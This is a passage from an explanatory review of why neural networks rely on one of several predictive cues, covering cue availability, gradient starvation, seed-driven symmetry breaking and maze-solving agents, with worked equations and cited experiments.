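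To vary the two properties separately, Hermann and colleagues generated artificial data in three steps. They first choose a label y, which is either +1 or −1. They then draw two numbers, z_s and z_c, from bell curves with a variance of 1, centred on yμ_s and yμ_c. The sign of each number is a clue to the label, and its predictivity is the probability that the sign is right:

ρ_i = Pr( y = sign(z_i) )

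A larger μ moves the bell curves for the two labels further apart and makes the clue more reliable. When μ is about 1.28, the sign is right 90% of the time. Finally, they turn the two numbers into an input x with 100 components:

x = α_s w_s z_s + α_c w_c z_c

Each w is a fixed random direction of length 1, and each α is an amplification factor. Multiplying α_s by 64 makes the cue's contribution to the input 64 times larger without changing how well it predicts the label. The researchers can also make a cue less available by nesting it, which means passing it through layers of a random network that the classifier then has to undo.

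The best possible classifier would use both cues to some extent, so a network that relies on a cue isn't necessarily biased. Hermann and colleagues therefore scored how much each network relied on one cue over the other, then subtracted the best possible classifier's score.

When both cues had a predictivity of 90%, the networks favoured the one with more amplification. With enough amplification, they favoured a cue even when it was less predictive than the other. The bias also grew with the number of layers. These results are averages over ten runs, which could hide differences between seeds.

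Hermann and colleagues also analysed very wide networks with two layers mathematically. If the network is linear, meaning that it only multiplies and adds, amplification causes no bias. If it uses ReLU units, a common type that outputs zero whenever its input is negative, then it is more sensitive to cue 1 than to cue 2 whenever

a₁μ₁ > a₂μ₂

where a is the amplification. For two equally predictive cues, the more amplified one always wins, and the difference disappears only if the amplifications are equal. For a rough idea of the trade-off, a cue that is right 85% of the time has a μ of about 1.04. By this rule it would overtake a cue that is right 90% of the time once its amplification was about 1.24 times as large. The derivation relies on several approximations, including one for the ReLU itself, so the exact threshold shouldn't be taken too seriously.

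Something similar happens in images. The researchers drew a circle and a square, each with a colour that helped predict the label, and varied their sizes. ResNet-18 relied more on the larger object when the two were equally predictive, and even when the larger one was somewhat less predictive. The gem in the original yellow-line maze had a similar advantage over the line, because it more often remained visible after the image was shrunk.

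### Does it matter what the network sees first?

A network's early training can also affect which cue it uses. In *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) assigned a texture to each of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and overlaid the textures on the images. In the first stage of training, the texture matched the object in anywhere from 10% (no better than chance) to 100% of the images, depending on the network. In the second stage, all the networks trained on images in which the texture was a strong clue to the label. The researchers then tested the networks on images whose texture and object belonged to different classes.

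The table shows how often the networks answered with the class of the texture, averaged over two architectures and three seeds.

| Texture matches in the first stage | Before the second stage | After 1 pass | After 48 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.8% | 82.7% | 100% |
| 25% | 29.0% | 94.1% | 100% |
| 50% | 55.8% | 98.1% | 100% |
| 75% | 74.7% | 99.4% | 100% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Early training made a large difference at first, but the second stage quickly erased it. Before the second stage, the networks in the top row avoided the texture but identified the object correctly in only 30.5% of the conflict images.

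In a simpler task with handwritten digits, the effect lasted a little longer. After one pass through the second-stage data, a small convolutional network followed the texture 13.5% of the time if the texture had matched in 25% of its first-stage images, and 77.6% of the time if it had matched in 75%. A small attention-based network was less affected, following the texture only 40.1% of the time even when the texture had matched in every first-stage image.

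The seed changes the order of the training data, and so what a network sees first, but this change is small compared with raising p from 10% to 75%. If 48 passes can erase that larger difference, a chance difference in the first few batches probably won't matter when one cue is much easier than the other.

Networks relied more on texture than on shape here, whereas Hermann and Lampinen found the reverse. The two results are compatible if a cue's availability depends on the particular image and not on whether the cue is a texture or a shape. Hermann and Lampinen put their textures inside simple geometric shapes, while Park and colleagues spread theirs over photographs of objects that are much harder to recognise. Brown and Young's maze results also fit this view, since a cross was a stronger cue than blue for their agents but a diamond was a weaker one.

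### Problems with the standard cue-conflict images

Much of what people believe about shape and texture comes from networks trained on ordinary photographs, where researchers can't make the cues equally predictive. Researchers usually test these networks on 1,280 cue-conflict images, made by a program that puts the texture of one object onto the shape of another, such as an elephant's skin on a keyboard. A network's shape bias is the number of images it labels by shape, divided by the number it labels by either shape or texture.

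Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, argue that this test measures preference badly. Some traces of shape remain in the textures, and the program does not control how visible each cue is, so in some images one cue nearly disappears. When they asked 88 people to identify the cues, agreement was 0.73 for shape and only 0.29 for texture, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If people can't agree on what the texture is, a network that ignores it may be unable to recognise it.

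The scoring also hides how much a network uses the two cues. A network that identifies 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same shape bias as one that identifies 80% and 20%. Another problem is that the test considers only a short list of classes. If a network ranks "rabbit" first and "cat" second, but rabbits aren't on the list, the test records "cat" and may credit the network with a cue it did not use.

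Kim and colleagues built a replacement, REFINED-BIAS, with 6,000 images in which each shape or texture appears in a purer form. They score each cue separately, according to how high the correct class ranks among all the network's possible answers. A standard ResNet-50 has a texture preference of 0.77 on the old test and 0.49, which is almost exactly neutral, on the new one. However, the new score measures something slightly different, because a network could recognise a pure shape and a pure texture equally well and still follow the texture whenever the two conflict.

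These criticisms apply less to the experiments with artificial images. Scimeca and colleagues varied colour and shape independently, so neither could leak into the other, and they scored each cue separately across all classes.

### When should the seed matter?

Availability may explain why these choices were lopsided, while maze agents trained with different seeds split between cues. The red and green channels show a yellow line equally well on a black background, so neither has an obvious advantage. In the drawings of Scimeca and colleagues, colour was much more available than shape, since a network needed about 15 times as many weights to learn shape. The seed should therefore matter most when the competing cues are close in availability, and very little when one is much easier to learn.

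This is an inference from separate studies, none of which varied the gap in availability between the cues step by step and counted how many seeds led to reliance on each one.

In a simple model, the easier cue has a head start d, and the seed adds a random push in either direction, normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation s. The easier cue wins when the total is positive, so it wins in a share Φ(d/s) of runs, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

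| Head start | Share of runs that choose the easier cue |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| 1 standard deviation | 84% |
| 2 standard deviations | 97.7% |
| 3 standard deviations | 99.9% |

At a head start of two standard deviations, all ten runs in an experiment would learn the same cue about 79% of the time, and a researcher who saw this would probably conclude that the seed had no effect. With 500 runs, about a dozen would learn the other cue. The same kind of process could therefore produce an even split in one experiment and near-unanimity in another. Real training is unlikely to follow this model exactly, but the model shows that a strong bias toward one cue is compatible with a real effect of the seed.

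The results from the textured mazes fit the inference. Agents' choices were more lopsided in these mazes than on black backgrounds, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek suspected that the textures favoured some colour channels over others. If they did, the channels also differed more in availability there.

The red-line agents, which split about evenly between a yellow line and a red gem, fit this explanation less well, since networks trained on the drawings of Scimeca and colleagues learn colour much more readily than shape. The two cues may be closer in availability in a tiny maze, where each object is only a few pixels wide and the agent learns from reward instead of labels. Nobody has measured how many weights an agent needs to learn each cue in that setting.

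When two cues predict the label equally well, different seeds also don't have to favor different cues, because every network might use both equally. In Hermann and colleagues' artificial data, each cue is sometimes wrong, so a network gains accuracy by combining them. In the maze, either channel is enough to find the line every time, so an agent gains little from learning the other, though some seeds apparently led to agents that used both.

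An experiment could test whether availability is the main reason the drawings and the mazes gave such different results. It would make two cues perfectly predictive, raise the amplification of one in small steps, and train a hundred networks with different seeds at each step. If the explanation is right, the networks should divide between the cues, or use both, when the amplifications are equal, and steadily fewer should rely on the weaker cue as the gap grows. If a substantial minority still relied on the weaker cue at a large gap, availability would not be the main reason.

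## Why does a network rely on one cue when both would work?

A network learns the easier cue first, but that alone doesn't explain why the harder cue often never catches up. Wolnitza and Dellen's network, for example, could learn the symbols but failed to do so when the dots also gave the answer. The usual explanation is that a network learns mostly from examples it still gets wrong or is unsure about. Once it can answer most examples confidently using the easier cue, it learns little more from them about the harder one. Researchers call this gradient starvation, after the gradient, the list of numbers that sets how far and in which direction training moves each weight.

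### How the push runs out

A network that sorts examples into two classes outputs one number per example, positive for one class and negative for the other. The margin, m, is the size of that number, counted as positive if the network has the right class and negative if it has the wrong one. Such networks usually train on the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−m)), which falls towards zero as the margin grows. Its slope determines how hard an example pushes on the weights:

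push = 1 / (1 + e^m)

| Margin | Push | Network's confidence in the right class |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.27 | 73% |
| 3 | 0.047 | 95% |
| 5 | 0.007 | 99.3% |

An example with a margin of 5 pushes about 75 times less than it did at the start.

Suppose a simple network has two weights, both starting at zero, and every example contains two perfect cues, one with strength 3 and the other with strength 1. The margin is m = 3w₁ + w₂. Training increases each weight in proportion to its cue's strength, so w₁ grows three times as fast as w₂. Each unit of w₁ also adds three times as much to the margin, so the strong cue contributes nine times as much as the weak one. When the margin reaches 5, the strong cue has supplied 4.5 of it and the weak cue 0.5.

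If the weak cue had been the only one, the same amount of training would have given it a contribution of about 2.6. On an example with only the weak cue, the network would then be 93% confident instead of 62%. The strong cue limited the weak one only indirectly, by raising the margin, which early in training shrank the gradient that both cues learn from.

In principle the weak cue could still reach 2.6, since the push never falls to exactly zero. But the total margin would have to grow to 26 first, which would take more than a billion times as long.

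The maze agents learned from reward instead of labels, but a similar factor applies to them. In policy-gradient reinforcement learning, training pushes up a rewarded move's score in proportion to one minus the probability the agent already gave that move. With two possible moves, this is again 1/(1 + e^m), where m is the rewarded move's score minus the other's. An agent that already heads for the yellow line by its green channel therefore gets little training signal to use the red one. This is an inference, because the main experiments on gradient starvation use classifiers.

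### Bright dogs and dark cats

Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, gave the effect its name. They considered a class in which every example contains one feature and only a fraction λ also contains a second. Neither feature ever appears in the other class, so each is a perfect sign of the class whenever it is present. They proved, under strong simplifying assumptions, that if training stops once the network is at least 1 − δ confident on every example in the class, its confidence on an example with only the rarer feature is at most

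1 / (1 + e^(−λ log((1−δ)/δ)))

If the rarer feature appears in a tenth of the examples and training continues until the network is 99.99% confident, this limit is 72%. But if both features appear in every example, λ is 1 and the limit is 99.99%, which is no restriction. The theorem therefore covers rare cues but doesn't explain why an agent would neglect one of two cues that are always present.

In one experiment, researchers brightened all the dogs and darkened all the cats in a set of photographs, then trained a standard network to tell them apart. It scored 100% on new photographs altered in the same way but 43.2% on untouched ones, which is worse than chance. The researchers concluded that the network used only brightness, and that brightness had kept it from learning other features, such as whiskers, because brightness was more frequent. But brightness is probably also much easier to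 extract than whiskers, and the experiment didn't separate the two explanations.

### A theorem about strength and coupling

Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) generalized the idea in *Gradient Starvation*. They assumed two classes, two features, and a network so wide that its weights barely move during training, which makes its output a linear function of the weights. They defined a feature as a direction in which the weights can move, and its strength as how much a small move in that direction changes the network's outputs over the training set. The network's response to a feature is roughly how much its final outputs depend on that feature.

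One feature starves another if making the first stronger lowers the trained network's response to the second. In symbols, with s₁ for the strength of the first and z₂* for the final response to the second,

dz₂* / d(s₁²) < 0

The main theorem is that this happens whenever the first feature is stronger than the second and the two are coupled, meaning that the same examples carry both. Without coupling, each feature has its own examples, so learning one doesn't reduce the gradient from the other's examples. The proof covers only weak coupling and relies on approximations to the training dynamics.

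A small change in the training data can determine whether a network uses one cue or both. Pezeshki and colleagues trained a network with 500 hidden units on two groups of points in a plane that only a curved boundary could separate, and it learned a boundary that used both coordinates. When they moved the points slightly, so that a straight line could just separate the groups, the network used only the horizontal coordinate and drew its boundary very close to the points. Longer training, a different optimiser, a different architecture and several standard regularisers did not restore the curved boundary.

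*Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) points out that Pezeshki and colleagues don't explicitly show gradients shrinking during training. Their theorem compares finished networks. *Beyond the Aggregation Dilemma* (2026) reports a direct measurement of gradients in networks that learned from several types of data at once, with images as the weaker source. In one network, the gradient reaching the image-processing part spiked early and then faded. The researchers attribute this to the dominant source quickly reducing the error that both sources shared. When they added a separate training signal, the image part kept learning.

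### Penalising confidence

Pezeshki and colleagues propose a remedy called Spectral Decoupling, which replaces the usual penalty on large weights with a penalty on large outputs:

loss = log(1 + e^(−m)) + (λ/2) · (output)²

Here λ sets the size of the penalty, which stops the network from continually reducing its loss by growing more confident through one cue. In the mathematics of very wide networks, the term that couples the examples cancels out.

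The researchers tested the Spectral Decoupling penalty on handwritten digits coloured red or green, where the task was to tell 0–4 from 5–9. The colour matched the label in 80–90% of the training images but only 10% of the test images. Ordinary training scored 23.7% on the test and Spectral Decoupling scored 68.4%, compared with 73.0% for a network trained on grey digits. The researchers warn that all the methods in this comparison used the test images to choose their settings, so the result shows only what the penalty can do when the test conditions are known in advance.

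The task was to tell blond from dark hair in photographs of celebrities, and blond men made up only 0.85% of the training set. A variant of the method with four settings to tune raised accuracy on the worst-performing group from 40.35% to 83.24%, while average accuracy fell from 94.61% to 91.64%.

The digit network still learned colour despite the penalty. When the researchers showed it colour without digits, it scored 9.4%, the same as the ordinary network, because both relied on colour, which now usually indicated the wrong label. But the ordinary network had almost complete confidence in its answers, while the penalised network's confidence was low enough for the shape of a digit to change its answer.

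This penalty probably would not help when the cues never disagree. In the two-weight example above, it would stop the margin from growing beyond a certain point, but every example would still push the weights in the same 3-to-1 ratio, so the strong cue would still contribute nine times as much as the weak one. In both of the researchers' image tasks, by contrast, some training examples broke the correlation, and those examples pushed the network toward learning the second cue.

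### Is it really about running out of push?

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argue in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* that a network relies on one cue because of the solution that training is heading towards. They gave a linear model one cue that was always right and another that was right 90% of the time but ten times larger, along with 298 columns of noise. After 50,000 passes through 1,000 examples, the training loss was around a billionth, yet the model scored below 50% on data where the larger cue was usually wrong.

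When a linear model can separate the classes perfectly, the logistic loss leads it towards the smallest weights that give every example a margin of at least 1. Reaching that margin takes a weight of 1 on the reliable cue but only 0.1 on the larger cue. The larger cue fails on a tenth of the examples, so the model memorises the noise in those, which still takes smaller weights overall than using the reliable cue. Puli and colleagues suggest losses that rise again once a margin passes a threshold, which encourages the same margin on every example. In their linear task, only the perfectly reliable cue can give every example the same margin.

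The two accounts are compatible for cues that always agree, since in the two-weight example the smallest weights that work also have a 3-to-1 ratio. They differ in whether longer training could remove the preference for the stronger cue. It won't if the weights that training converges to already favour that cue.

### Shortcuts as the fastest patterns to learn

*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) traces the preference to the neural tangent kernel, a table with a row and a column for every training example. Each entry measures how much a small training step on one example changes the network's output on another. The entry for two photographs with the same background might be large, because training on one changes the output for the other.

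An eigenfunction of the kernel is a pattern of outputs across the data, such as "positive on water backgrounds, negative on land", that training can strengthen without distorting. Its eigenvalue is the speed at which this happens. For a very wide network trained on squared error, the remaining error along a pattern with eigenvalue λ after time t is

e^(−ηλt) × the error at the start

where η is the learning rate. If one pattern has ten times the eigenvalue of another, then by the time its error has fallen to 1%, the error of the slower pattern has only fallen to 63%.

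Lim and colleagues analysed linear networks on data that fall into clusters, with most examples in clusters that share the shortcut. They proved that the patterns belonging to larger clusters have larger eigenvalues, so the network learns them first. These patterns also keep more influence after training has finished. For clusters with average spread σ² whose centres are at right angles and at distance 1 from the origin, a cluster with a share π of the data gets a final weight of

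π / (σ² + π)

If a shortcut cluster holds 45% of the data, an exception cluster holds 5%, and σ² is 1, the weights are 0.31 and 0.05. If the clusters are very tight, both weights are close to 1 and the imbalance nearly disappears. So the shortcut's lasting influence depends on both the size of the clusters and the spread within them.

This result uses squared error, which has no bias towards the largest margin, so Lim and colleagues conclude that the margin can't be the only cause of shortcuts. They also show that when the penalty in Spectral Decoupling becomes very large, a linear network ends up with the same balance between patterns as under squared error, including the shortcut.

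For real images, the researchers measured how closely a label matches the leading eigenfunctions of a ResNet-18. On two photograph collections, the shortcut label matched better than the true label. This is weaker evidence than the proof, because the researchers chose the shortcut labels based on the trained network's answers. They acknowledge that the theory assumes a linear, very wide network and that their measure can miss some shortcuts. The clusters also make the shortcut dominant by giving it most of the examples, whereas every example in the yellow-line maze contains both cues.

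### Does the network lose the other cue?

A network often doesn't rely on one cue alone. Hermann and Lampinen found that the less favored cue was still partly decodable in many cases. In their artificial data, however, the exclusive-or cue was reliably decodable only when the network was using it, and more flexible classifiers did little better at recovering it.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained networks to tell waterbirds from landbirds when every waterbird appeared over water and every landbird over land. On the worst combination of bird and background, the network scored 38.4%. When the researchers replaced the background with plain grey, it scored 94%, nearly as high as a network trained only on grey backgrounds. But these networks had already been trained on a large collection of ordinary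 photographs, so they may have been able to recognise birds before the experiment began.

In a second experiment, the researchers trained a network from random weights on images with a 0 or a 1 in the top half and a harder object in the bottom half. The two halves always agreed in training, and the network scored 0% on the worst group when they disagreed. The researchers then retrained only the last layer on a small balanced set. The network could now classify images by the bottom half with high accuracy when the object was a digit (7 or 9) or a piece of clothing, but not when it was a car or a truck.

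A control in the paper's appendix weakens the case that the network had learned the harder cue all along. Kirichenko and colleagues repeated the test with a network trained only on the simple digits in the top half. Retraining its last layer gave 92.5% on the digit task, 92.1% on clothing and 61.4% on vehicles. The network trained on both cues did about the same on clothing and vehicles, and clearly better only on the digit task, at 99%. A general ability to process images may therefore be enough to make a cue decodable, even if training taught the network nothing about it. However, when the two halves agreed in only 95% or 99% of the training images, the network trained on both cues beat the control on all three tasks.

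*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines a reinforcement learning agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese, which during training was always in the top-right 5 by 5 squares of the maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the corner and sometimes to the cheese. Even so, 11 of the 128 channels in a middle layer tracked the cheese. The researchers replaced the activity in these channels with activity recorded in another maze. At the squares where the routes to the cheese and the corner split, this changed the agent's most likely move in 40% of mazes if the cheese had been in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% if it had been in the same place. They could often send the agent to a location they chose by changing one of the layer's 32,768 values.

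The cheese was not fully redundant for this agent, because it could be anywhere within the corner region and the agent had to find it to finish. The network may retain less information about a cue that adds nothing. Still, if a cue doesn't control the agent's behavior, it is safer to call it "not used" than "not learned", unless someone has looked inside the network and compared it with a suitable control.

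Retraining only a network's last layer takes little compute, and *Complexity Matters* (2024) finds that it works by reducing the network's reliance on the part that handles the shortcut. The paper also finds that the parts handling the two cues may not be separate when the cues are similarly complex, especially if data are limited. Retraining may therefore be least reliable when the cues are closely matched, which is probably also when the seed matters most.

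### What puts one cue in front?

These theories all assume an imbalance between the cues from the start. Pezeshki and colleagues' theorem requires one feature to be stronger, and Lim and colleagues give the shortcut more examples. *Syntax vs. Semantics* (2026) extends gradient starvation to transformers, the type of network behind most language models. It assumes that the loss curves much more steeply along grammatical features than along features of meaning. This imbalance is easy to find when one cue is more available than the other.

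The yellow line's two colour channels are more evenly matched. If both cues in the two-weight example had strength 1, each would supply half the margin. If one weight started 0.1 ahead, it would end 0.1 ahead, because training would change both weights by the same amount. Starvation by itself would therefore not enlarge a small accidental lead, and a network with a lead that small would use both channels almost equally.

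Many of the maze agents strongly preferred one channel, so something must have enlarged the difference, and one candidate is depth. In a network with a hidden layer, the gradient on a weight depends on the size of the weights it connects to. In the equations of Tachet des Combes and colleagues, the network's output therefore grows at a rate proportional to its current size until the gradient fades. If each channel has its own path through the network, a path that starts slightly ahead also grows slightly faster, and gradient starvation then leaves the other little time to catch up.

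## How does a random seed decide which cue wins?

The seed can determine which of two evenly matched cues wins by giving one a slightly larger starting weight, if training then enlarges the difference. This growth of a small random difference between equivalent options into a definite choice is called symmetry breaking. Whether it happens in a neural network depends on the number of layers and the size of the starting weights, which is easiest to see in a network small enough to solve by hand.

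### A two-cue example

In this illustrative example, which doesn't model any particular experiment, every input contains two cues that both equal the label, either +1 or −1. The network multiplies the cues by weights w₁ and w₂ and adds the results, so its output is (w₁ + w₂) times the label. Any two weights that sum to 1 therefore fit the training data perfectly.

Each cue passes through its own chain of three layers, and each layer multiplies it by the same positive number u. The weight on a cue is therefore u³. Write e for the part of the label that the network still gets wrong, 1 − u₁³ − u₂³. If training reduces the squared error, ½e², in very small steps (called gradient flow), each u grows at the speed

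du/dt = 3u²e

Because of the u², a cue with a larger u grows disproportionately faster. If u₁ is twice u₂, it grows four times as fast. The equation also gives the speed at which 1/u changes:

d(1/u)/dt = −(1/u²) · 3u²e = −3e

Because both cues share the error e, 1/u₁ and 1/u₂ always fall by equal amounts, so the difference 1/u₁ − 1/u₂ stays constant throughout training.

Suppose the seed starts u₁ at 0.011 and u₂ at 0.010. The difference between 1/u₂ and 1/u₁ then stays at 9.09 throughout training, so we can calculate u₂ from u₁ at any point.

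| u₁ | u₂ | u₁ divided by u₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.011 | 0.010 | 1.1 |
| 0.10 | 0.052 | 1.9 |
| 0.50 | 0.090 | 5.5 |
| 1.00 | 0.099 | 10.1 |

By the time the error reaches zero and training stops, the first cue's 10% lead has become tenfold. Each cue's weight is the cube of its number, so the first cue ends with a weight of 0.999 and the second with 0.001.

The next table compares different depths and starting values. The first cue always starts 10% ahead, and every network ends with no training error.

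| Layers | Starting values | Final weight on cue 1 | Final weight on cue 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.11 and 0.10 | 0.505 | 0.495 |
| Two | 0.11 and 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Three | 0.55 and 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| Three | 0.11 and 0.10 | 0.87 | 0.13 |
| Three | 0.011 and 0.010 | 0.999 | 0.001 |

With one layer, both weights grow at the same speed, so the small gap between them never changes. With two layers, each u grows in proportion to its size, so the ratio between the two u's stays at 1.1 (the weights are the squares of the u's, so the ratio between the weights stays at 1.21). The ratio grows only with three layers, and it grows more when the starting values are small, because the weights then grow for longer before they eliminate the error.

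In a cue-conflict test, where the first cue points to +1 and the second to −1, the network in the fourth row outputs 0.87 − 0.13, or about 0.73, so it follows the first cue. If we swap the two starting values, the output becomes −0.73 and the network follows the second cue. The two networks have identical learning curves, so we can't tell them apart from their training scores.

### When one cue is stronger

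If the first cue is a times as strong, so that it equals a or −a instead of +1 or −1, then 1/u₁ falls a times as fast as 1/u₂, and 1/u₁ − a/u₂ stays constant.

A cue takes over when its 1/u has fallen from a large number to roughly 1. From small starting values, the time this takes is proportional to 1/(a·u₁) for the first cue and 1/u₂ for the second. The weaker cue gets there first only if

u₂ > a · u₁

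The weaker cue wins only if its head start is larger than the other cue's advantage in strength. This condition also describes the basins of attraction, which are the sets of starting weights from which training leads to the same kind of solution. Here the border between the two basins is the line u₂ = a·u₁.

How often the weaker cue wins depends on how much starting values vary between seeds. Suppose their natural logarithms are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.2, so that most starting values are within about 20% of the typical one. The logarithm of the ratio between the two cues' starting values then has a standard deviation of about 0.28, and the weaker cue wins in the following share of seeds.

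| Strength of cue 1 relative to cue 2 | Seeds in which cue 2 wins |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 1.3 | 18% |
| 1.5 | 8% |
| 2 | 0.7% |

One mechanism can therefore produce both an even split between seeds and a rare outlier. At a strength of about 2.3, roughly one seed in 500 would learn the other cue, which is about how often an agent like Agent-439 turned up in the white-line experiment. This doesn't mean that Agent-439 arose this way, because we could choose a strength to match almost any frequency.

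The calculation gives the same curve as the model in which the easier cue has a head start d and the seed adds a random push. In that model the head start was an assumption, but here it follows from the training equations and equals the logarithm of a.

The percentages are very sensitive to the assumed spread. If the standard deviation were 0.1 instead of 0.2, a cue half as strong as the other would win in fewer than one seed in a million. If the standard deviation were 0.4, the weaker cue would win in 11% of seeds. Estimating how often the weaker cue wins therefore requires knowing both how much stronger the other cue is and how much the starting weights differ between seeds in the relevant direction.

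The example gives each cue only one path through the network, whereas a real network has many. It also has no randomness after the start, so a tiny change to a starting value matters only if the two cues are almost exactly level. In Summers and Dinneen's experiments, however, a one-bit change to a single weight mattered about as much as a new set of starting weights. They didn't measure the choice of cue, but their result suggests that the starting weights don't fully determine the outcome in a real network.

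### How large are the basins in a real network?

Nobody can write down the border between basins in a real network, but Scimeca and colleagues estimated the size of the basins for the four cues in their drawings.

The researchers first needed a separate ResNet-20 for each cue, one that relied on that cue. Ordinary training nearly always produced a network that relied on colour, so they trained networks on the full grid of images, labelled by the cue they wanted each network to use. They then added a random change to a network's weights, trained it for another 50 passes through the data, and checked whether it still relied on the same cue. They measured the basin by the size of the smallest change that made the network switch cues.

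Networks that relied on colour returned to it even after large changes, while those that relied on other cues gradually switched to colour as the changes grew. Colour had the largest basin, followed by shape, size and orientation.

Scimeca and colleagues say this order largely matches the networks' preferences. Colour is first and orientation last in both, but the middle two are swapped. With photographs of faces, the order of the basins matched the order of preference (ethnicity, gender, age), but the networks didn't clearly settle on any cue within the 50 passes.

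They also drew curves through the space of possible weights, each connecting a network that used one cue to a network that used another. Every network on a curve had almost no training error. The cue the networks used usually changed once along the curve, and quickly. On the curve from colour to orientation, the networks kept following colour until close to the orientation end. The worked example also has a curve of this kind, which consists of all the pairs of weights that add to 1. When the two cues are equally strong, the cue the network follows changes exactly halfway along it.

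These measurements suggest that colour solutions are easier to reach, but they don't establish what share of seeds would reach them. The radius of a basin around one finished network is a poor guide to the basin's volume, because in 10,000 dimensions a ball with a 1% larger radius has about 10⁴³ times the volume. Basins are also unlikely to be ball-shaped, and an ordinary training run starts from random weights that may be far from any finished network.

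Their explanation for the abundance of colour solutions comes from earlier theoretical work on randomly chosen weights. The probability that such weights encode a particular function is at most about

2^(−cK + d)

where K is the complexity of the function and c and d are constants. Every extra unit of complexity lowers this limit by the same factor, so complicated functions should be very rare. But this is a statement about picking weights at random. Training moves the weights a long way from where they started, and could favour a function for other reasons, including how fast its weights grow.

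### Learning as a race

*The Neural Race Reduction* (Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen, 2022) describes training as a race between pathways through a network, in which the speed of each pathway's growth is central. It analyzes linear networks with switches that turn pathways on or off depending on the input, because these networks can be solved exactly.

In the main task, a network has to connect each of M input sources to each of M outputs, which makes M² combinations. It could use a separate pathway for each combination or send them all through one shared hidden layer. Both solutions fit the training data perfectly, but only the shared one works on combinations missing from training.

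The shared pathway wins because every combination helps to train it. The hidden layer grows in proportion to P/M², where P is the number of combinations that pass through it. With 10 sources and 10 outputs, P is 1 for a separate pathway and 100 for a fully shared one, so the shared layer starts with a hundredfold advantage. This corresponds to a very large a in the worked example.

With an advantage that large, a different seed should rarely change the winner. Consistent with this, training curves from small random weights closely followed the theory's single predicted curve over 10 repetitions. The advantage shrinks when each input source appears with only a few outputs in training. In simulations, the shared solution dominated reliably only once training covered about 40% of the combinations, and the same threshold appeared in networks trained on handwritten digits and small photographs.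 The seed might have more influence below that point, but Saxe and colleagues report averages and don't say whether individual runs differed.

They also found that the race depends on small starting weights. With large starting weights, the network still reached zero training error, but it kept most of its initial random features and failed on the untrained combinations. In the worked example, too, the three-layer network that started at 0.55 and 0.50 ended with a much more even mixture than the one that started at 0.011 and 0.010. A seed might therefore produce a sharper choice between otherwise well-matched cues when the starting weights are small.

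### One choice per class

The closest theoretical counterpart to the maze agents' split is probably Allen-Zhu and Li's "multi-view" theory, from *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning* (2020). They developed it to explain why averaging the answers of several networks (an ensemble) improves accuracy, even when the networks differ only in their seed.

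They propose that many images contain several cues that are each enough to classify them. You can recognise a car by its wheels, headlights or windows, but a photograph from the front might not show the wheels. In their simplest example, there are two classes with two cues each. In each class, 80% of the images contain both cues, 10% contain only the first, and 10% contain only the second.

For each class, the network first learns one of the two cues, which is enough to classify 90% of the images correctly. These images soon contribute almost nothing to the gradient, as in gradient starvation. The other 10% are too few to teach the network the second cue, so it then memorises them by their noise. It ends with 100% accuracy on the training images and 90% on new ones. Which cue it learns for each class depends on its starting weights, and each cue has a 50% chance.

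Allen-Zhu and Li proved a general version for a two-layer network with many classes. If a fraction μ of the images are missing a strong cue, the error on new images is almost always between 0.49μ and 0.51μ, whatever the starting weights. In each class, about half of these images show only the first cue at full strength and the other half show only the second, so the network gets about half of them wrong whichever cue it learns. Two networks that each learned one of the two cues at random in every class would have nearly the same accuracy, but they would have learned the same cue in only about half the classes.

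The maze, by contrast, has only one target, so an agent makes a single choice. Two agents that choose differently can therefore differ throughout a conflict test, not just on some of the classes.

The proof relies on the same kind of accelerating growth as the worked example. Allen-Zhu and Li use a smoothed ReLU whose output for small inputs is proportional to a power of the input. They use the fourth power in the main proof and say that the result holds for any power of three or more. Three is also the lowest whole power at which a relative lead grows in the worked example. The standard ReLU has no such curve, so a two-layer network that uses it might not behave in the same way, although extra layers could have an effect similar to the curve's.

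The cues don't have to be equally strong either. Allen-Zhu and Li allow one cue to be consistently stronger than the other in the data and prove that the starting weights can still make the network learn the weaker one first. This corresponds to the weaker cue having a head start larger than *a*.

Their evidence from real networks is more indirect. They trained ten networks on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, changing only the seed. Each scored about 71.7%, with a standard deviation of 0.43 points, but averaging their outputs gave 76.9%. A network of the same size trained to match the ensemble's outputs scored 73.7%, so a single network of this size could learn more than it normally did.

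Heatmaps of the parts of car images that ten networks responded to also differed between seeds. A heatmap shows where a network responds but doesn't establish which cue it needs, and two networks that respond to different parts of a car could still give the same answer when cues conflict. The gain from averaging is better evidence that the networks differ, but it doesn't show which cues they use.

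Different seeds don't guarantee different cues. In *Predicting is not Understanding* (Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad, 2022), the researchers wanted several models trained on the same data to use different features. They note that different starting weights do not always produce significantly different models, so they added a penalty that forced the models to differ. We would expect different seeds to produce similar models if one cue in the data is much stronger than the rest.

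### What reinforcement learning adds

Because a reinforcement learning agent generates its own training data, a small early lead for one cue could in principle feed itself.

The worked example suggests that whether reinforcement learning makes the choice between cues more lopsided depends on what changes in the data. Suppose an agent that relies on the green channel reaches the yellow line more often and so collects more reward. Each success trains both channels, because the line appears in both. In the equations, this multiplies the growth of both cues by the same factor, so 1/u₁ − 1/u₂ stays constant. The agent learns faster, but the final balance between the cues is the same.

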